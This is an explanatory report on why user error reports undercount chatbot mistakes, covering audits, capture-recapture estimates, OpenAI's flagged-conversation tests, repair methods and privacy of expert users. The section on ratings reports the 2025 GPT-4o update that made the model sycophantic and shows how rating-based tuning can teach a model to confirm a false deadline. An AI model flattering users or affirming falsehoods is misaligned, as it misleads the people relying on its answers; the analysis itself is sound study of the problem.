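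Some evidence suggests that specialist questions are harder for models. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found that five openly available models gave wrong answers to 57.4% of the specialist questions they attempted and 34.0% of the general ones. The gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points for every model. But more than half of the 64 specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed around popular misconceptions, so the gap may partly reflect questions chosen to mislead. Only two of the specialist questions concerned professional law. The models also ran with their reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so the rates are weak evidence of how often leading products make errors.

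Another sign of the difference is that LMArena, which ranks models by having users compare the models' answers, keeps a separate ranking for "the hardest prompts from expert users." *Studying the Frontier* explains that these prompts distinguish the best models more clearly. The ranking uses only the hardest prompts, so it does not show how difficult experts' questions are on average.

Experts may also ask better questions, which would lower the error rate in the answers they get. Sadi and colleagues asked each question again without a key detail, such as the name of the person it was about. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. A lawyer will probably mention that the partnership uses the calendar year, while a business owner may not know that it matters and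 may just ask when "the return" is due.

In the exam experiment reported in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, novices also asked the assistant more questions than experts did, often pasting in the exam question word for word. Experts relied more on what they already knew. If people use chatbots in the same way at work, lay users will receive most of the routine answers, and expert reports will contain little information about those answers.

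### Which errors people notice and report

Some kinds of error are much easier to notice than others, so the mix of errors in users' reports differs from the mix in the model's answers. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, of which 100 are invented references and 900 are subtle misstatements of a rule. If users notice half of the invented references and 5% of the misstatements, and are equally likely to report either kind once they notice it, invented references will make up more than half of the reports but only a tenth of the errors.

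The students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey may have been subject to this effect. Nearly a quarter of the comments in which they described a problem concerned wrong or non-existent sources, more than any other kind. Models do invent references, but a reference is also unusually easy to check by searching for its title. There is no equally simple test for a misstated rule. The wording of an answer seldom helps readers spot an error, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' experiment contained no expression of doubt.

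Few users who notice an error take the trouble to report it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined how 372 Google developers used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. This suggests that people at work rarely stop to press a button, but it is not the reporting rate in the formula, because nobody knows how many turns contained an error that the developer noticed. A language model classified about 7% of the turns as expressing negative feeling, so the developers showed dissatisfaction much more often in what they typed than through the buttons.

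Frustrated users may also leave. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four, although the correlation was only 0.15. If the experts who notice the most errors are the first to stop using a product, error reports will decline even if the product has not improved.

Users who do give feedback are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, which makes them convenient for studying trends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses these ratings, warns that the raters chose to take part and may favour conversations that went notably well or badly. They may therefore be less likely to rate an ordinary-looking answer with one wrong date.

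Product design also affects the reporting rate. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed the feedback tools in 32 AI products and features with the help of staff at eBay. Common problems included tools that were hard to find, unclear terms and little attention to what users would gain from giving feedback. A developer who fixes these problems should expect more reports. A developer who releases the redesign and a new model in the same week cannot tell from the reports alone whether the new model is worse.

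### Fields and languages with few experts online

So far, the share of experts and the error rate have varied separately. The two-field example is more worrying because the field with fewer experts among its users also has more errors. A plausible reason is that people whose professions keep them online also write a great deal there, and models learn from what they write.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which measured how often models invented references in four academic fields, fits this explanation. The rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The paper attributes this order to training data, because AI researchers post their work openly while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. If this is right, models are least reliable in the fields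 whose practitioners are least likely to be there to correct them. But four fields are too few to establish the cause, and they may differ in other ways.

Manual trades may be the extreme case. Production workers, including bakers, hold 5.7% of US jobs, but their tasks account for 0.7% of consumer conversations in Yin and Ogut's data. Construction workers hold 4.1% of jobs and account for 0.2%. If a chatbot gives a wrong proving temperature, hundreds of home bakers may follow it before a professional sees it.

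Small languages have the same problem, and the absolute numbers are also small. Suppose users ask 10,000 tax questions in a language with few speakers, and every rate is the same as in the tax column of the table. The chatbot will give 600 wrong answers, but the developer can expect only 0.7 reports and has a nearly even chance of receiving none. The real error rate may well be higher than in English if the model has less text about that country's tax law to learn from. A developer who took the lack of reports as a sign of accuracy would neglect the users with the least protection.

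### Surges after publicity

Reports can also rise suddenly because an error has been publicized. After a newspaper reports that a chatbot gives bad advice about liver tests, more people ask it the question, more of them know what to look for, and more of them report the error. Three of the four quantities in the formula rise at once, even though the error rate may be falling because the developer has already started fixing the problem.

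Drug regulators have long experience of such surges. They collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples from the World Health Organization's database of nearly 40 million such reports. Up to 1998, the database held one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism. In 1999 there were 42, where the overall frequencies of the vaccine and of autism in the database would have predicted 0.4. A fraudulent study, since retracted, and the media attention it attracted caused the increase. The vaccine had not changed, and it does not cause autism. Reports linking autism with other vaccines also rose.

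A surge of reports about one problem can hide others. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, and account for 43% of the reports of that condition in the database. The statin reports made rhabdomyolysis look so common across the database that cases involving venlafaxine, an antidepressant, did not stand out until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the venlafaxine pattern was visible in data from 2003. Thousands of complaints about one notorious medical answer could similarly hide a new cluster of medical complaints.

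### How drug safety uses incomplete reports

Fusaroli and colleagues describe stages in drug reporting that closely match the formula. Someone takes the drug and has a reaction, somebody recognises it as a possible effect of the drug, and somebody decides to report it. The report is then coded and transmitted, which can lose or distort information. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* also notes that a reaction recognised at the bedside may never reach the national system.

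Medicine is ahead of AI in measuring how many problems go unreported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had counted reactions by intensive monitoring and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. Across the studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. In general practice, the median was lower for more serious reactions (80%) than for all reactions (95%), but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious ones.

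Multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor would give an unreliable estimate of the number of reactions, because the share that goes unreported varies widely between studies. At the median, each report stands for about 17 reactions. It stands for between five and six if 82% of reactions go unreported, and for 50 if 98% do. A quarter of the studies fall below that range and a quarter above it, so a regulator who used the median for every drug could be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction. Reporting can differ even between similar conditions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

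The factor for any one system can also change. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, reports to the European database increased after new legislation took effect in 2012, apparently mainly because patients and other non-professionals reported more non-serious reactions. The FDA, the US drug regulator, therefore warns users of its public database that reports cannot be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. It adds that many reports are duplicates or incomplete and that nobody has verified the information in them.

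Drug regulators use reports of suspected adverse reactions to decide what to investigate. One common method, disproportionality analysis, compares the number of reports that mention both a drug and a reaction with the number expected if the two were unrelated. A chatbot developer could do the same with fields and types of error. Suppose it has 10,000 confirmed corrections, of which 5% concern tax and 8% concern wrong dates. If the two were unrelated, about 40 corrections would concern wrong dates in tax answers. If there are 120, the developer should look at how the model handles tax deadlines.

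The excess may still have a harmless explanation. The drug database has 36 reports of stunted growth with polio vaccine, more than three times the expected 11. But small children receive the vaccine, and they are also the patients in whom doctors notice stunted growth. Among children aged four weeks to two years, there were 34 reports, compared with an expected 31. Tax answers contain many dates, so the developer should compare them with answers about court deadlines, visas and benefits. If 24% of the corrections in those fields also concern dates, the developer should expect 120 out of 500 for tax.

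Even then, the tax dates may be wrong far too often, because the comparison shows only that tax does not stand out among similar fields. To find out how often the answers are wrong, somebody has to examine answers that nobody complained about. A developer has an advantage over a drug regulator here, because the developer's logs contain the good answers as well as the bad ones, while the regulator's database has no record of the people who took a drug without incident.

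### Auditing a random sample

The most direct remedy is to draw answers at random from each field and have experts check them. Because the developer chooses which answers to examine, the estimate doesn't depend on how often ordinary users notice and report errors. If experts check 500 tax answers and find 30 wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4% and 8%. If they check 500 programming answers and find 10 wrong, the estimate is 2%, give or take 1.2 points. These two audits would correctly show that tax is the weaker field, which the 86 and 73 reports did not.

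To halve the margin of error, the experts must check four times as many answers. If each takes fifteen minutes, 500 answers take 125 hours, and a developer may want to cover dozens of fields. The error rate is even harder to estimate when errors are rarer. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 500 would contain about five errors, and the plausible range would run from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%.

A model grader can slightly reduce the amount of expert checking needed. Suppose it reads 10,000 tax answers and flags 1,000 as doubtful. Experts then check 250 flagged answers and 250 unflagged ones, and find errors in 40% of the first group and 2.2% of the second. Weighting these rates by the size of each group again gives an error rate of about 6%, with a margin of about 1.8 points instead of 2.1. The gain is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers. Skipping those would save half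 of the experts' time but miss a third of the errors.

An audit also assumes that the auditors are right. If they caught only 60% of errors and objected to 1% of right answers, they would mark 4.5% of the tax answers as wrong when the true figure was 6%. A developer who knows both rates can correct for them:

true error rate = (share marked wrong − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

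Here that is (0.0454 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or 6%. The correction widens the margin to about 3 points, and more if the two rates are uncertain. Auditors who have time to look things up should do better than 60%.

The sample must also represent the field, and one of two practical obstacles to this is access. Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT Enterprise using automated classification, and no researcher read individual customers' messages. If a developer can audit only consumer conversations, the result may not apply to law firms with enterprise accounts.

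The other obstacle is deciding which answers belong to the field. Yin and Ogut cite an analysis in which automated labelling assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the task of editing written material, although only 1.6% of workers have jobs that include that task. A lawyer's request for a client letter could easily get the same label. If the letter gave the wrong filing date, an audit of "tax questions" would miss the error.

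### Reweighting by known usage

A developer that can't afford an audit can at least divide the number of expert reports in each field by the number of answers experts saw there. In the two-field example, programming experts saw 300,000 answers and sent 72 reports, or 24 per 100,000. Tax experts saw 20,000 answers and sent 14.4 reports, or 72 per 100,000. The reporting rates differ by a factor of three, as the error rates do, even though programming experts sent more reports in total.

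This adjustment works only if experts in both fields are equally likely to notice and report an error, and ask equally difficult questions for their field. If programmers were twice as willing to report, they would send 48 reports per 100,000 answers, and the error rate would seem only one and a half times as high for tax as for programming. The adjustment estimates the ratio between the two error rates, but not either rate itself. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few reports. With about 14 from tax experts, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.7 to 5.3.

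Yin and Ogut used a similar correction when studying whether jobs with more exposure to AI had lost employment. They replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of the workforce. The estimated effect shrank by 93% when the usage data came from Claude and by 42% when they came from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. The correction adjusts for which occupations appear in the data, so a developer could use it to account for how many tax lawyers use its product. It can't account for what those lawyers ask, because no representative source records which tasks people in an occupation bring to a chatbot.

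Collecting more data from the same users does not help with either problem. Ten times as many reports would make the estimate more precise, but it would still apply only to those users. Weighting also cannot produce an estimate for a group that has sent no reports. If no baker has sent a correction, multiplying by the number of bakers in the country still gives zero.

Even when the estimate for each field is good, the overall error rate depends on how the developer weights the fields. Suppose 90% of answers concern programming, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% concern tax, with an error rate of 6%. Weighted by traffic, the overall rate is 2.4%, but if the fields count equally, it is 4%. The traffic-weighted rate describes the average answer today, though the equal-weight rate may be more useful to a developer who expects more accountants to sign up or who thinks a wrong tax answer matters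 more than a wrong programming answer.

### Comparing two channels

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many errors nobody has reported. Suppose users submit 200 distinct errors through a report form, and a separate expert panel finds 150, of which users had already reported 30. Users had reported 30 of the panel's 150 errors, or 20%. If they reported 20% of all errors, there are 200 / 0.20 = 1,000. Users and the panel together found 320 different errors, which leaves 680 that neither group found.

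Allowing for chance alone, the plausible range is roughly 700 to 1,260, but the assumptions behind the estimate add more uncertainty than chance does. The model must stay the same while both channels are collecting reports. The developer must recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same error. If it missed 10 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Most importantly, errors found by one channel must be no more likely than the rest to be found by the second.

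That last assumption will usually be false, because obvious errors are easy for everyone to find. The next table shows a case with the same counts of 200, 150 and 30, but with 2,200 errors in total.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Found through the form | 100 (50%) | 100 (5%) | 200 |
| Found by the panel | 50 (25%) | 100 (5%) | 150 |
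| Expected in both | 25 | 5 | 30 |

The standard calculation still gives 1,000, less than half the true number. Most of the errors found through both channels are obvious ones, so the form seems to have caught a fifth of all errors when it caught only a twentieth of the subtle ones. Errors that many people encounter also lower the estimate, because each channel has more chances to find them, as does a news story that leads both groups to look at the same answers.

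If the developer can tell obvious errors from subtle ones, it can estimate them separately. The estimates are 100 × 50 / 25 = 200 obvious errors and 100 × 100 / 5 = 2,000 subtle ones, both of which are correct. But the second estimate depends on only five matches. Two more would lower it to about 1,400, and two fewer would raise it to about 3,300. The estimates also leave out errors that neither channel could find, such as those based on a misconception shared by the whole profession.

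The estimate can also be too high. If programmers use the form and the panel consists of doctors, the two groups will rarely find the same errors, and the small overlap will inflate the estimated total. A developer should therefore compare channels within one field. Both channels will generally favour obvious errors, and when they do, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

The result is also a count of distinct errors, not an error rate. The wrong partnership deadline counts once whether it appears in one conversation or, as in the original example, in 101. To learn how many users received it, the developer has to search the logs for the question.

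## Turning corrections into tests and repairs

A developer can use a confirmed correction to test the next model, repair the current one, or both. Outsiders can see more of the testing than the repairs, because OpenAI publishes results from conversations in which ChatGPT users flagged errors.

### OpenAI's test of flagged conversations

OpenAI keeps a set of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users flagged factual errors by earlier models. It has new models answer the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two measures: how often an answer contains any factual error, and how often it repeats the specific error the user flagged.

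Suppose the set includes the tax lawyer's question. A new model gives the right deadline but wrongly adds that the partnership itself pays income tax on its profits. The answer contains an error but doesn't repeat the flagged one. If the model instead gives the April date, it fails on both measures.

The table shows results that OpenAI reported for this set in 2026.

| Model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
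|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false; answers 18% less likely to contain any error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | The previous Instant model | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; flagged errors repeated significantly less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 30% lower |
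| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; flagged errors repeated significantly less often |

The gap between OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5.4, which come from the same prompts, suggests that answers with errors in this set often contain several, so fixing one error still leaves a bad answer. Suppose each answer contains twenty independent claims. If the share of false claims falls by a third, from 8% to 5.4%, the share of answers with at least one error falls from 81% to 67%, a relative drop of only 18%. If the share of false claims had started at 1%, the same one-third reduction would have cut the share of answers with an error by 31%.

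The figure for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chats, comes from an entry in the *Public evidence library*, a website that catalogues published claims. According to the entry, GPT-5.5 Instant also produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

The July and August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, look inconsistent because they come from different comparisons. In July, OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5, and in August it compared an updated Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model the update replaced in ChatGPT.

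Some of the August improvement may come from shorter answers, which have less room for mistakes. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the updated Sol was tuned to be briefer and that its answers were about 68% less likely to contain an error than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. On the HealthBench medical test, its answers were 21% shorter on average. If other answers shrank by as much and made proportionally fewer claims, length alone would reduce the share of answers with an error by at most about a fifth, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

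OpenAI found that Astra's gains over Sol were largest at very low reasoning settings. The launch post for Astra also gave a hallucination rate, but it is unclear whether this came from the flagged conversations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the post first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, then the original figures again. Astra's apparent reduction in errors relative to Sol therefore went from 66% to 79% and back in little more than a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary with the version of the model, the surrounding software and the particular run. The variation it described, a few percentage points, is large relative to a rate of about 4%.

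OpenAI still uses the test. Two of its documents from October 2026 include a section on cases flagged by users: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

### What the results leave out

OpenAI warns that error rates on the flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that had already gone wrong. For comparison, AIgazine reports that GPT-5.2 made a major error in 5.8% of its answers to prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations. A 33% improvement on the flagged set does not mean that ordinary users see a third fewer false claims.

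OpenAI's descriptions of the test omit the number of conversations, the fields they cover and who flagged them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the Astra system card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test. If the share of answers with an error fell from 81% to 67% on 1,000 conversations, the margin of error on that 14-point drop would be about 4 points. On 50 conversations, it would be about 17 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

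The fields matter because user reports come disproportionately from fields with many experts online. If most of the flagged conversations are about programming, a large improvement on this set is little evidence that the model has improved on tax.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether anyone confirmed that the flagged statements were false. Suppose the set contains 1,000 flagged statements, of which 200 are actually true. The old model repeats 400 of the 800 false statements and 180 of the 200 true ones, so its measured error rate is 58%. The new model repeats 200 of the false statements and 190 of the true ones, for a rate of 39%. It repeats half as many real errors, but the measured rate falls by only a third. A model that also stopped repeating the true statements would score even better.

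The factuality results from Anthropic and Google described earlier come from prepared questions with known answers, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's results on flagged conversations.

### Why past failures flatter a new model

Even an unchanged model will do better when retested on questions it previously got wrong, because some of those errors happened by chance. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the title of a report on AI chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, sums up the problem.

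Suppose a model answers 10,000 prompts. It always gets 500 of them wrong, and it has a 5.3% chance of error on each of the other 9,500, which produces about 500 more errors. The developer records all of these roughly 1,000 failures and runs the same model on those prompts again. The model fails on the same 500 prompts, but on only about 26 of the other 500. Its error rate on the set is about 53%, so nearly half of the errors appear to have been fixed even though the model hasn't changed.

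The developer can remove this effect by rerunning the old model alongside the new one and comparing the two new scores. If the model had not changed, both scores would be 53%. OpenAI appears to do this, since it reports its results relative to an older model on the same prompts.

But rerunning the old model doesn't make the comparison fair, because the developer chose the prompts that model got wrong. Suppose a different model is also wrong on 10% of all prompts and also has 500 prompts it always gets wrong, but the two sets of 500 aren't identical. The table shows how the two models would do on the old model's 1,000 recorded failures.

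| Persistent faults that the models share | Old model's errors | New model's errors | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 526 | 526 | None |
| 300 | 526 | 347 | 34% |
| None | 526 | 78 | 85% |

The two models are equally accurate in every row. The 34% in the middle row is close to the improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, although OpenAI's figure is based on claims and the table is based on answers. GPT-5.4 may well be more accurate than GPT-5.2, but a test built only from the older model's failures couldn't show that.

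The repetition measure is even more vulnerable to this problem, because the user flagged the exact statement that the old model got wrong. In July, Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. This could happen if Sol were about as accurate but made different mistakes, or if OpenAI had trained it on the corrections.

OpenAI recognises the same effect in its safety tests. The Astra system card reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of the harmful requests in one test. OpenAI says it expected this because the prompts were designed to get past earlier models' safeguards.

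The August results for Sol are more convincing because OpenAI also tested it on two other sets of prompts. One represented ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, and the other contained difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rates fell by roughly 60% on both sets and on the flagged conversations. If testing on the flagged conversations had greatly overstated its progress, the improvement there should have been larger than on the other two sets. Luna, a smaller model, improved by about 30% on the flagged and fact-heavy prompts and by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial ones.

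A developer could also collect failures from the new model once people are using it, and rerun the old model on those. The old model would then make fewer errors, 347 to the new model's 526, as the middle row of the table shows. Averaging the two comparisons would show that the models are equally accurate.

Another option is to use past conversations without selecting for failure. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data. It had both Sol and GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer in each conversation, and a model labelled the results. OpenAI used this method, which it calls deployment simulation, mainly to predict unsafe or deceptive behaviour. To test it, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates of such behaviour with the rates in real use. The two rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed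 content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

Such a sample would give a fairer comparison of factual errors, but a developer would need many more answers because most of them would be right. The developer could use the random sample to estimate how much a model has improved, and the flagged conversations to find out which errors remain.

### Choosing a repair

A failed test doesn't show the developer how to fix the model. The same wrong date could come from an old web page, from the training data or from a guess, and each cause needs a different repair.

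| Repair | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a source or knowledge base | An outdated or mistaken document | The model may ignore the correction |
| Change when or where the model searches | Facts that change, such as deadlines | Answers take longer, and web pages can be wrong |
| Train on the corrected answer | Stable facts that many people ask about | Slow, and hard to undo if the correction is false |
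| Train the model to admit uncertainty | Obscure facts it has not learned reliably | It may decline questions it would have got right |
| Preference tuning on ratings | Tone, clarity and errors that most users can see | It can reward false answers that users like |

A developer can correct an entry in its own knowledge base the same day, but it cannot correct every web page, and publishing the truth elsewhere may not be enough. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims from the internet both before and after the charity had written about those claims.

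A model can also ignore a correction that the developer includes in its input. Pelc and colleagues built an Intel feedback system that adds users' factual corrections to the documents the model reads and their style guidance to its instructions. They tested it on 80 questions about wireless technology, reworded from real users' questions. The system found relevant feedback for 76 of the questions, but used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had pointed out that a manufacturer used two of three listed models but not the third, and the system's new answer still listed all three.

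The system also gave every comment the same weight, regardless of its age or the author's expertise. A lawyer's current correction might therefore count no more than an older one from someone who had confused partnerships with companies. Developers can use the date and evidence in each record to decide which correction takes priority. They should also check both whether the system found the right entry and whether the model's final answer is correct.

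Changing how a model searches can fix errors that nobody has reported. If the lawyer's record shows that search was off, the developer could have the model look up every filing deadline, which would also help with forms no expert has asked about. If search was on and the model relied on a page written before the law changed, the developer could favour official or more recent sources. But where popular pages are wrong, as in the plant biodiversity question from Yazan and colleagues' experiment, more searching may only confirm the error.

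Training on the corrected answer makes more sense for a fact that will not expire. A medical model that writes "basilar ganglia" needs to learn "basal ganglia", and a developer could correct the transcription errors in its training data so that the next model does not learn the wrong term. A corrected tax deadline, however, may be out of date by the time the model is released. A false correction is also harder to remove from a model than from a database, where someone can delete the entry.

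Training a model to admit uncertainty doesn't require a correct answer for every obscure question, and it can prevent errors that no expert has found. Suppose a model answers 100 tax questions and gets six wrong. After the training, it declines ten, including three of those six. This halves the errors, but seven users lose a correct answer. That may be worthwhile for questions about filing deadlines, because a user who gets no answer can ask an accountant.

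### When ratings reward agreement

Preference tuning on users' ratings is the riskiest of these repairs for factual errors. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later because of this behaviour.

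In its 2 May account of the episode, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it acknowledged can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several.

OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The update did well in offline evaluations, and the users who tried it in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later concluded that this was the wrong decision.

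The same thing can happen with factual errors. Suppose 1,000 business owners who believe their partnership return is due on April 15 ask a chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot agrees with half of them and gives the other half the right date. The owners who hear what they expected give 20 positive ratings and two negative ones. Those who learn that the deadline is a month earlier give ten positive and eight negative. A model trained on these ratings would learn to confirm the wrong date, even though every owner rated the answer honestly.

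After the episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to testers' judgments, and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch even when other measures looked good. When it released GPT-5 that August, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's advances. *Pushback in a Haystack* shows that sycophancy persists in newer models.

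Ratings are still useful for finding answers that need checking and for repairing faults that most users can judge, such as confusing explanations. Developers should not use them to decide which of two factual claims is true. A developer that wants to use preference tuning for factual errors can use confirmed corrections to pair each false answer with a correct one of similar length and tone, so that the model is less likely to learn a preference for style instead.

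### Whether one repair fixes related errors

A repair can fix the answer to a user's exact question but not to related ones, as happened when Google removed its liver-test summaries. A model that learns the right partnership deadline may still give wrong dates for everything that depends on that deadline.

Pelc and colleagues' experiment on wireless technology gives little evidence on this point, because each test question reworded one that had already received feedback. One of their examples, however, suggests that the system had trouble learning general lessons. A user had complained that an answer about a technical feature didn't point to the relevant entry in the company's issue tracker. When asked about the feature again, the system described it but still left out the entry. The researchers suggest that the system should learn from all its past feedback to include such pointers whenever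 it describes a feature.

A developer can look for related errors by writing several questions about each important correction. For the lawyer's correction, some answers should use the March date and others should not. The table assumes US federal returns for a calendar tax year.

| Test question | Right answer | What a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's question in different words | March 15 | The repair depends on the original wording |
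| When is the partnership's return due with a six-month extension? | September 15 | The model has not applied the new date |
| When must an S corporation, a company taxed much like a partnership, file? | March 15 | A related rule is also wrong |
| When must an ordinary corporation file? | April 15 | The model has applied the correction too widely |
| When was a partnership's return for 2014 due? | April 15, 2015 | The model has replaced the old rule in its history as well |

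The developer should ask these questions both before and after the repair. If the model got the date for an S corporation wrong before the repair, the lawyer has found a wider problem. If it gave the right date for an ordinary corporation before the repair but gives March afterward, the repair has caused a new error. An expert can write such questions in a few minutes, but a reviewer from another field may not know which rules are related.

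The cause of the error affects how far a repair is likely to spread. If all the wrong dates come from one outdated guide, replacing the guide may fix them together. Training on a single question and answer is much less likely to correct the other dates.

### Keeping some corrections out of training

A developer that trains a model on all available corrections can't use them to test whether the model has become more accurate in general, because the model may have memorised the answers. The developer should therefore keep a random share of the confirmed corrections out of training.

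All corrections about the same fact have to go into the same set, either training or test. If one lawyer's report about the partnership deadline goes into training and another's goes into the test, the model will be tested on an answer it was trained on. It is safer to keep closely related facts in the same set too, including the dates in the table above.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 confirmed corrections and holds back 200. It then trains two versions of the next model from the same starting point, one with the other 800 corrections and one without them. The figures below are invented.

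| Error rate | On the 800 corrections used in training | On the 200 held out |
|---|---|---|
| Version trained without corrections | 53% | 53% |
| Version trained with corrections | 12% | 45% |

The version trained with corrections makes far fewer errors on the 800 it was trained on. On the 200 held-out corrections, its error rate falls by only 8 percentage points, so most of the improvement does not carry over to other facts. That drop could be chance, because the margin of error with 200 corrections is about 10 points. Both versions have the same starting point and are tested on the same past failures, so this comparison largely avoids the bias toward the new model that arises when comparing an old model with a new one.

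OpenAI uses a similar method in one of its safety tests for Astra. Half of the prompts in each part of the test came from an attacking model that the company had not used to produce training data. OpenAI does not mention any such separation in its description of the flagged conversations. If it also trains on those conversations, the new model may repeat fewer errors partly because it has memorised the corrections.

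If a developer holds back corrections for use in tests, users may continue to receive answers that it knows are wrong. A developer should not do this with a dangerous medical error. For most other errors, it can correct the live product through search or a knowledge base, keep the correction out of training, and run the test with those sources switched off.

The held-out set also needs maintenance. Some answers will appear on web pages that later enter the training data, and others will go out of date. After a few releases, the developer can move the old corrections into training and hold back new ones. If Congress moves the partnership deadline again, the developer has to update the answer key before the next test, or a model will lose points for giving the right date.

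## Privacy of expert users and the people they mention

To maintain a test set of user corrections, a developer has to keep people's conversations for years. Conversations with experts are especially sensitive, because the details that help a reviewer judge a correction can also reveal who wrote it and whom it concerns.

### How a correction identifies its writer

Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that its advice about a childhood epilepsy drug is wrong. The country has 400 specialists in the field. The doctor mentions working in a region with 2% of them, which leaves eight people, and treating a type of epilepsy that a quarter of them specialise in, which leaves two. If the doctor also names a hospital, only one may remain. Anyone could then find the doctor's name in a public register or on the hospital's website, even though the doctor never gave it.

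The calculation assumes that the subfield is as common in that region as elsewhere. If the regional hospital is known for treating this type of epilepsy, all eight doctors might fit the description, but otherwise the writer may be the only one who does.

"A tax lawyer who has filed dozens of partnership returns" could be any of thousands of people, but a similar description of an expert in a small field might fit only a few. Experts in small fields are therefore the easiest to identify, and developers already receive few reports from them.

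Some corrections identify the writer even if they mention no specialty or region. A user who writes "Our trial found the opposite, but we haven't published it yet" must be one of the few people who know the results. A developer would value this correction because the information isn't available online. Once the trial is published, the writer will become easier to trace.

### Evidence from published interviews

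In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals about their use of AI. The company had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that seemed to discuss published work. A widely available language model with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

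Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them, so some may have expected more protection.

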